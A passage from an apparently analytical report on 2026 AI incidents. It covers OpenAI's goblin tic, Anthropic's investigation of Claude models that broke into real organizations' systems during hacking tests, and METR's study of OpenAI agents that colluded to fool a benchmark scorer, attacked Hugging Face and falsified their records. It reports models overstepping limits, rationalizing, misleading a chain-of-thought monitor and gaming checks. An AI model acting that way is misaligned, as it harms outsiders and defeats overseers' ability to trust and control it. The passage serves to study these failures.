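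These experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they also show that a habit learned under one persona can stay confined to it. In ChatGPT, the habit may have spread to other personas because of something in the earlier training or the later reuse of Nerdy answers. The training method could matter too. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by example, whereas OpenAI used a reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, a cheating shortcut learned under one prompt appeared at similar rates under others.

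The figures from real use fit OpenAI's training curves poorly. PC Gamer reported that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the habit had spread proportionally to every personality, mentions under each would have risen about 40-fold, as they did under Nerdy. Perhaps later training suppressed the goblins outside Nerdy, or the curves covered only part of the process. OpenAI does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

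### How GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. Most of that drop could have happened without any change to the model, because moving every Nerdy conversation to an average personality would cut goblin mentions by about two thirds, given the shares above. GPT-5.5, released later, never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

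OpenAI attributes the spread of goblin metaphors to a feedback loop. During reinforcement learning, some of the model's playful answers happen to contain goblins, and the Nerdy reward makes such answers more likely. Developers later use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce everything in them, including the goblins, without a further reward. The resulting model mentions goblins more often, and its answers can become examples for the next model.

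The loop would spread the habit most directly if developers reused Nerdy answers without the Nerdy prompt, since the model would then learn to put goblins in replies to ordinary requests. OpenAI doesn't say whether the examples kept their prompts. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". After investigating further, it identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

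The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop in another developer's model, involving text that no reward was meant to encourage. Random tokens briefly interrupted the model's chain of thought, and the reasoning that followed mostly ignored them. The report concludes that the tokens probably reinforced themselves because they appeared in successful answers, which earned a reward. Mentions of goblins could have become more common in the same way, even if the Nerdy signal didn't specifically reward them, provided that they appeared often enough in answers it scored highly.

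GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the delay after November did more harm than the first figures suggested. An earlier investigation might have kept the goblin metaphors out of GPT-5.5. It is unclear how much of the habit GPT-5.5 learned from old examples and how much from the Nerdy reward, if that reward was still in use when training began.

### Which repairs treat the cause

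Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins, filtered examples with creature words out of its training data, and added an instruction to Codex's prompt.

If the diagnosis is right, removing the reward for goblin metaphors removes their original cause. It can't change what a finished model has learned, and it would not stop a new model from learning the metaphors from old examples. The data filter is meant to prevent the latter. OpenAI was right to do both, because either the reward or the old examples could be enough to keep the metaphors appearing in new models.

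A filter based on words is necessarily crude. It has to allow legitimate uses of "frog", and it will miss any creature not on its list. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes a similar problem with random tokens. Its automatic detector was useful for tracking them but too imprecise to decide which answers should lose their reward.

The Codex instruction suppresses the goblin metaphors without fixing their cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, but by then its training was too far along for a new reward or data filter to help. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without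 the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, but the changes to the reward and the data could help models trained afterward.

A developer that wants to keep a playful personality might try to confine it to one system prompt instead. Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for changing how the model answered with no system prompt. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Under the training prompt, the share rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. OpenAI's models are far larger, so this result only suggests what might work for ChatGPT.

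### The missing training run

OpenAI measured where the goblin metaphors appeared, which signal favored them and how their numbers grew during training. The claim that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit is an inference from these measurements. The inference is good, and much better supported than the diagnosis of GPT-4o's flattery, but the two curves could also have risen together because another signal encouraged whimsical metaphors under every prompt.

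To test the Nerdy reward's effect directly, engineers would take two copies of the same model from before the goblins multiplied, train them identically except that only one received the reward, and count goblins in their answers to ordinary prompts. Two further runs, with creature words filtered out of the fine-tuning examples, would separate the reward's effect from that of the reused answers. OpenAI has published none of these runs. They would not require training a whole new model, since OpenAI could see the habit growing within a single training run.

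*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a smaller test of this kind. It examines how a trait, such as a preference for one animal over another, can pass from a judge to a model through the judge's scores. The researchers scored every answer with two judges and wrote the reward as r = c + αs, where c is the average of the two scores and s is half their difference. The model receives the original reward when α = 1 and only the part on which the judges agree when α = 0.

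With α set to 0, the trait did not transfer in either setting tested, although training changed the model just as much and its answers were still valid. The part of the reward that carried the trait accounted for only a few percent of the reward's variance. A slight bias toward creature words could therefore be enough to teach a habit, even if most of the Nerdy reward had nothing to do with goblins.

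### What outsiders could measure

Researchers outside a company usually can't compare reward signals, so their investigations of verbal tics tend to stall. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper about how language models correct themselves for emphasis, describes an earlier attempt by Juzek and Ward to explain why models overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the cause was the models' architecture, their method of choosing words or their raw training data. The results were consistent with a role for training on human feedback, but Juzek and Ward could not identify it as the source.

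The public learned about the goblin metaphors from Codex's instructions, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub and which banned talk of goblins. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported on the ban. Arena, a site where people compare models, then plotted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that GPT models' use of them had changed over time. OpenAI's ban did not affect these figures because Arena ran the models without it.

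*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* collects several of the theories that people soon offered. The writer Scott Alexander guessed that a few of the people who rated answers had liked goblin imagery, and that a quirk of training had exaggerated their approval. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation, but it blamed a signal designed for a personality and did not mention raters' tastes.

The post also describes a failed attempt to reproduce the habit. When asked ten times, without a system prompt, to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 always answered "giraffe", while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned a goblin in ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure. The author took these results as evidence against an origin in training on human feedback, but accepted OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. OpenAI's models were using goblins as metaphors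 for contracts and software bugs. The test did not measure this, because a request to name a creature gives a model no reason to use a metaphor.

OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so its figures don't show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. The company does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Outsiders could produce their own counts by giving successive models the same long, playful conversations without the Codex instruction. They would also have to count the other creatures, to avoid mistaking a switch from goblins to raccoons for a fix.

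## Anthropic's revised diagnosis of four cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, four Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organizations while Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. Anthropic has released two of the four, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model.

The incidents are worth studying alongside complaints about deployed products because Anthropic diagnosed them in unusual detail and then revised its diagnosis. In July it mainly blamed the test environment, but in September, after experimenting on the models, it concluded that they had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

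### Four models outside their test environment

Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it described the outside systems |
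|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
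| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's information, after failing to abandon the exercise | Part of the exercise |

The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. On September 9, Anthropic published an assessment of all four incidents. It had found the one involving Opus 4.6 only in August and had not yet studied it as closely as the others. METR, an independent evaluator, had also agreed to investigate.

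### Why the first diagnosis relied on the models' word

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Designers of hacking exercises often make their targets look realistic, so a realistic target would not be enough to show that a model had left the exercise.

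The evidence for this belief came mostly from the models' chains of thought. But the July account contained signs of something worse than a mistake. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic reported both facts and criticized how far Mythos 5 had gone, but still put most of the blame on the environment.

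*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) repeated the explanation that Claude had believed it was still in the simulation. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in the article, was more concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests as they ran.

A chain of thought can't establish what a model believed, because a model that sincerely mistakes the internet for a simulation could write the same words as one that is justifying a decision to carry on. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the false belief was a root cause, correcting it should stop the attack.

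Anthropic had partly changed its view by August 31. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two suspected faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company did not yet know whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. In September it settled on "biased reasoning", meaning a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and "recklessness", meaning it keeps working on its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

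The revised diagnosis still treats the operational failure as a cause and adds to it. A sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection was a root cause by the counterfactual test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the industry had a problem with its supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures.

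But models respond very differently to the same opportunity. Anthropic reran the incident from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the software. Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of the reruns, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back in all of them. Mythos 5's training is therefore also a root cause.

### How Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence

Anthropic used four methods in its September assessment: reading the chain of thought, asking follow-up questions, rerunning edited transcripts, and examining the model's internal activity. Reading the chain of thought is the simplest, and outsiders can do it too, because the company published the Mythos 5 transcript. But models don't always write down what influences them.

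To check the model's written reasoning, Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only three results, or about 1%, to be real. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Anthropic describes the 1% as a share of all actions, but the run contained about 1,880 actions, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set.

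Not all of this large gap is bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model only commented spontaneously. The original model had also read a prompt that ruled out internet access, which was a good reason to doubt any single sign that the environment was real.

That reason should weaken as the signs accumulate. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and each new clue is independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven clues, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real, and after fourteen the probability should be more than 99%. A realistic simulation would produce many of the same clues, so those should count for less. But it is harder to explain why an exercise would include security companies' scanners that installed the model's software, and Mythos 5 dismissed even those as scripted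 actors.

For the follow-up questions, Anthropic cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answer. Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation as the evidence against this grew. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, at about action 1,400.

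The harness compacted the conversation twice, each time replacing older material with a summary. Acknowledgments fell after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the model's answers depended heavily on what remained in its context.

The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be inaccurate, unless the model had no settled belief to report.

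The chain of thought misled a monitor that used another Claude model to review transcripts, much as it had misled Anthropic's staff in July. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it and left the messages, tool calls and results.

### Rerunning the incident with different evidence

Resampling tests a suspected cause by changing it. Investigators choose a point in the transcript, edit what the model has just read, and let it continue from there many times. Another model then counts how often the original model still takes the harmful action. Because the rest of the transcript stays the same, the edit probably explains any difference between the edited and unedited runs.

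Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from two points, one while it was still exploring its connection and the other just before it committed to publishing the software. The company added signs of a real system in some runs and signs of a simulation in others. At the later point, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. At the earlier point, the model acted outside the test environment in between 74% and 89% of runs, whatever Anthropic added.

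Mythos 5's attacks did not become less common when it was made to doubt, in most runs, that the systems were fake. This is the best evidence against the July diagnosis, because the doubt should have reduced the attacks if the model had attacked only because it thought the systems were fake. In one run it wrote that it was looking at the real thing or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

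Anthropic added a line stating that Mythos 5 had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica built for exercises. The model then never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the software. These results fit a model that stops only when it is sure its target is real, which is closer to recklessness than to lying. But the model may have taken the statement that the machine was not a replica as a rule about what it could attack.

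Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted the reminder at different distances from a harmful action and counted how often Mythos 5 stopped.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity override the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Alternatively, any instruction may lose influence as more text follows it, whatever that text contains. Engineers could test which explanation is right by filling the turns after the instruction with unrelated, harmless work.

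As one remedy, Anthropic asked outside evaluators in August to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that might be false. This is sensible advice, but under either explanation, a rule that appears only once, at the start of a run with nearly 1,900 actions, may have much less influence on the model long before the run ends.

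When a resampled run continues for several turns, another Claude model has to invent the tool results, which may be unrealistic. Each resampled run also begins with the model's earlier misbehavior in the transcript, which may encourage more of it. Both problems affect edited and unedited runs alike, so they cast more doubt on the absolute rates than on comparisons between the two.

Anthropic nevertheless trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to defend here, because both rely on the model to know why it acted and to report it honestly, which is what the investigation had to establish.

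### Signals from inside the model

With the fourth method, Anthropic looked for doubts that the model did not write down. As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Anthropic used two tools to interpret these activations.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two language models. The first receives an activation *h* and describes it. The second receives only the description and produces *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the original numbers. Training minimizes the squared distance between them, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If the second model can rebuild an activation from a description that mentions rabbits, the activation probably contained something related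 to rabbits.

This process does not ensure that every statement in the description is true. Given a passage about Korean history, for instance, the tool named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. They also warn that the results are useful for comparisons but are not calibrated, so finding a theme in 20% of cases does not mean that the model was 20% confident of it.

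The other tool, the template lens (T-lens), compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. If an activation closely resembles the average before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even when it writes something confident. The tool produces only a score for each word, so it can't show what the uncertainty is about.

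Both tools found hints that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded. When the model described its environment as simulated, the T-lens detected words expressing uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder indicated that it was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did.

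Anthropic rightly regards these results as weak and inconclusive. It gives no comparable autoencoder figure for a run that was actually simulated. If the tool indicated "real" for 15% of similar actions in such a run, a rate of 19% would mean little. The autoencoder is also built from language models, so it may itself have inferred that a web page was real.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier evidence that these tools can detect a model's belief that it is being tested. An activation might instead encode some other difference between the test conditions, such as how artificial the prompt looks, and would then change in the same way. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released versions of these tools mostly summarize their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

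Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and found them in 103 (4%). In one case, the autoencoder described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that this description could simply be a summary of the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

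The internal research model gave a similar result. When Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those it continued anyway, and 10 of the 210 (4.8%) showed stable signs of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But if that comparison used only the 15 remaining answers, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing no signs even if they occurred at the same 4.8% rate (0.952<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.48).

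Experiments on smaller models also suggest relying more on resampling. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. The agent was no more accurate when it had access to natural language autoencoders, or to either of two other tools for reading activations, than when it had only the transcript.

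In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the autoencoders in several ways, but the improved versions were no better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and the central question about Mythos 5 concerned what it would have done if it had thought its target was real. The internal evidence raised a suspicion that the model's statements were insincere, but the case for biased reasoning and recklessness would be almost as strong without that evidence.

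### Different faults in the other models

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified its target as real in 89% of its follow-up answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission to attack. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model answered every time that it did not. Resampling confirmed that permission mattered more than whether the target seemed real.

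| What Anthropic added to Opus 4.7's transcript | Runs in which it still engaged with the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always only to read information |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and reached the wrong conclusion. It judged only 31% of the evidence it had gathered to be real, while separate copies of the model judged 66% to be real. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias in every follow-up answer on the subject.

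In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that this model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic resampled from that point, running the model for up to 10 more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each group of 10 actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945<sup>10</sup>). If the decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely, and it could not have learned from a single transcript how unusual the good outcome was.

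Giving the internal model a way to quit made a large difference. When Anthropic said it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every run within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task, but a fault in the evaluation harness stopped it. The model tried seven more times, so a working exit could well have prevented that incident.

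### The search for a cause in training

Mythos 5 went wrong through biased reasoning. Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of this tendency but found no definitive cause.

Anthropic first built 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, ran each one five times per model, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, respectively.

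Anthropic concluded that biased reasoning had declined over time. The decline was not steady, because Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, averaged about 2.4. Mythos 5 scored better than Opus 4.7, so this measure doesn't explain why Mythos 5's behavior in the incident was so much more worrying.

Anthropic then examined records of reinforcement learning. If the rewards encouraged biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training, as goblin metaphors did at OpenAI. An automatic classifier flagged mild forms of it in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In the most common form, the model argued that the tests would not check whether it had obeyed an instruction. The rate did not rise during training in any of the five models examined, and for Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% to 2.0%.

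A much rarer pattern resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or program was fake. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had no available solution. The websites really were fake, and Anthropic suggests models trained largely in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain the kind of excuse Mythos 5 gave, but not why the model gave it so persistently.

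The flat and falling rates are only moderate evidence that the rewards were not responsible. OpenAI had compared the scores of answers with and without goblins on the same task. Anthropic could have compared the rewards for episodes with and without biased reasoning in the same way, but it published no such comparison. The tendency might also have come from an earlier stage of training.

A decision about Mythos 5 itself provided a better lead. Anthropic had trained two versions. Training for the first included a few environments designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by giving the model an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Training for the second omitted these environments, which staff suspected made the model lazy, and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions.

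The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing the environments was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

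In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a new branch from a point midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider range of alignment environments. The model's average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at that point. The new branch ended at about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5, which is good evidence that such environments reduce biased reasoning. OpenAI published no controlled training run of this kind for its goblins.

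The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the incident. The new branch had a broader set of environments than the set Anthropic had removed, and the company did not report how the original version scored. It also did not separately test the penalty for clarifying questions, which might make a model less likely to ask whether it may attack a target.

### New tests before release

Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the problem because none of its hacking exercises combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such exercises to its standard tests. An automated auditor simulates the model's surroundings, including a realistic internet, and tries to provoke misbehavior.

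Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs of one such exercise. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

Both newer models took severe actions much less often than Mythos 5, but no less often than some older models. Opus 4.6 took such actions in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, although both had scored worse than the newer models for biased reasoning. A model can evidently reason with less bias and still do more harm, perhaps because it is more persistent or more capable.

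Another test used coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. The company suspects that reward hacking explains most of the differences. One reason is that a model it deliberately trained on flawed environments carried out simulated attacks that its released models did not.

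The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. A more basic problem is that in every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. In the real incident, the model wrongly dismissed good evidence that the internet was real, and a simulation can only imitate such evidence.

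Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated. When they did, they also took severe actions less often. The second improvement is more reassuring because it would still protect outsiders if a model again mistook the real internet for a simulation.

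## Late discovery and outside investigation of agents' actions in 2026

Users can complain about a flattering answer because they read it, but an agent may work for hours with nobody watching, and the people it affects may never learn that a model was involved. The earliest of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not start reviewing its transcripts until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

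### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missed set in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator that had not yet reported any findings. The fourth incident was in that set.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

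Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because the engineers already knew what those incidents looked like and there were only four. A search with an independent 75% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup>).

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On October 9 Anthropic reported on milder cases from its evaluations and its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

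- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's statement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

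On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form saying it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Philadelphia Police Department said it first learned of the tip from Anthropic. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the department.

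CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after Claude submitted the tip. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) says the company discovered the tip after two months. If so, Anthropic took nearly three more weeks to notify the police. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) quotes the police as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

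Anthropic and the police agree on what happened but not on how serious it was. As Anthropic says, the tip did little damage, but only because it ended up marked as spam. None of Anthropic's safeguards had stopped it. If it had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them that a model had made it up.

Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This resembles the recklessness the company had diagnosed in its cybersecurity incidents. Persistence less obviously explains the false tip. If a developer tells a model to invent a task for a page that contains a form, and then to perform the task, the model may understand the instruction to mean that it should submit the form. Engineers could test this by rerunning the exercise on copies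 of such pages, with and without a rule against submitting anything. If the rule eliminated false submissions, the exercise's instructions would be a root cause.

Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). The suspension should protect outsiders from these tests even if the diagnosis is wrong, but it doesn't cover employees' everyday use of Claude, the other source of the cases in the report.

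### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than any of Anthropic's incidents, each of which involved a single model working alone. On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

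Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, joined them under contract. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running models.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data and because the first set of transcripts was incomplete. The extra time let them correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work.

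### How the investigators inferred a motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received a task that a flaw in the benchmark made impossible. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, so they had little reason to steal answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of their effort over the next two days trying to fool the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

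The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never added the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

This is better evidence of motive than the models' own statements that Anthropic relied on in July. Other agents acted on the agents' messages, so a false account of the goal would have misdirected the whole effort. The inference also depends partly on what the agents already had, which can be checked without relying on their word. Engineers could test the inference in a sealed environment by telling new agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the inference is right, most of the interest in attacking other systems should disappear.

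Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the Hugging Face attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks, so OpenAI can't explain the attack as a simple misunderstanding of what the task allowed. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had claimed that the company it attacked was part of its exercise.

### What METR could not check

To read all 1,300 transcripts during six days on site, three people would each have had to finish about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of their estimates come from small samples. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, for example, 9 had received assignments that originated with the main coordinator, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

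The transcripts were also imperfect evidence because the agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and had succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, but they may have missed some. A small share of the agents' communication was missing from the data as well.

The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board. It can help explain why more than half of them joined the attack, but not how they differed from the tens of thousands that never took part.

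OpenAI also barred the investigators from studying its earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. The Decoder reported that METR, after the incident, called for independent investigations into whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would address the root causes. METR thought that such an investigation might take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. By that standard, METR's work at OpenAI was the narrower kind, since it explains what the agents were trying to do but not which part of their training made them willing to attack another company to do it.

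OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's because it drew partly on METR's findings. METR, in turn, did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to verify it. METR's account also stops on July 13. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code. This fits METR's conclusion that agents were trying to understand the scoring, but METR's investigation did not check it.

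### Independence under contract

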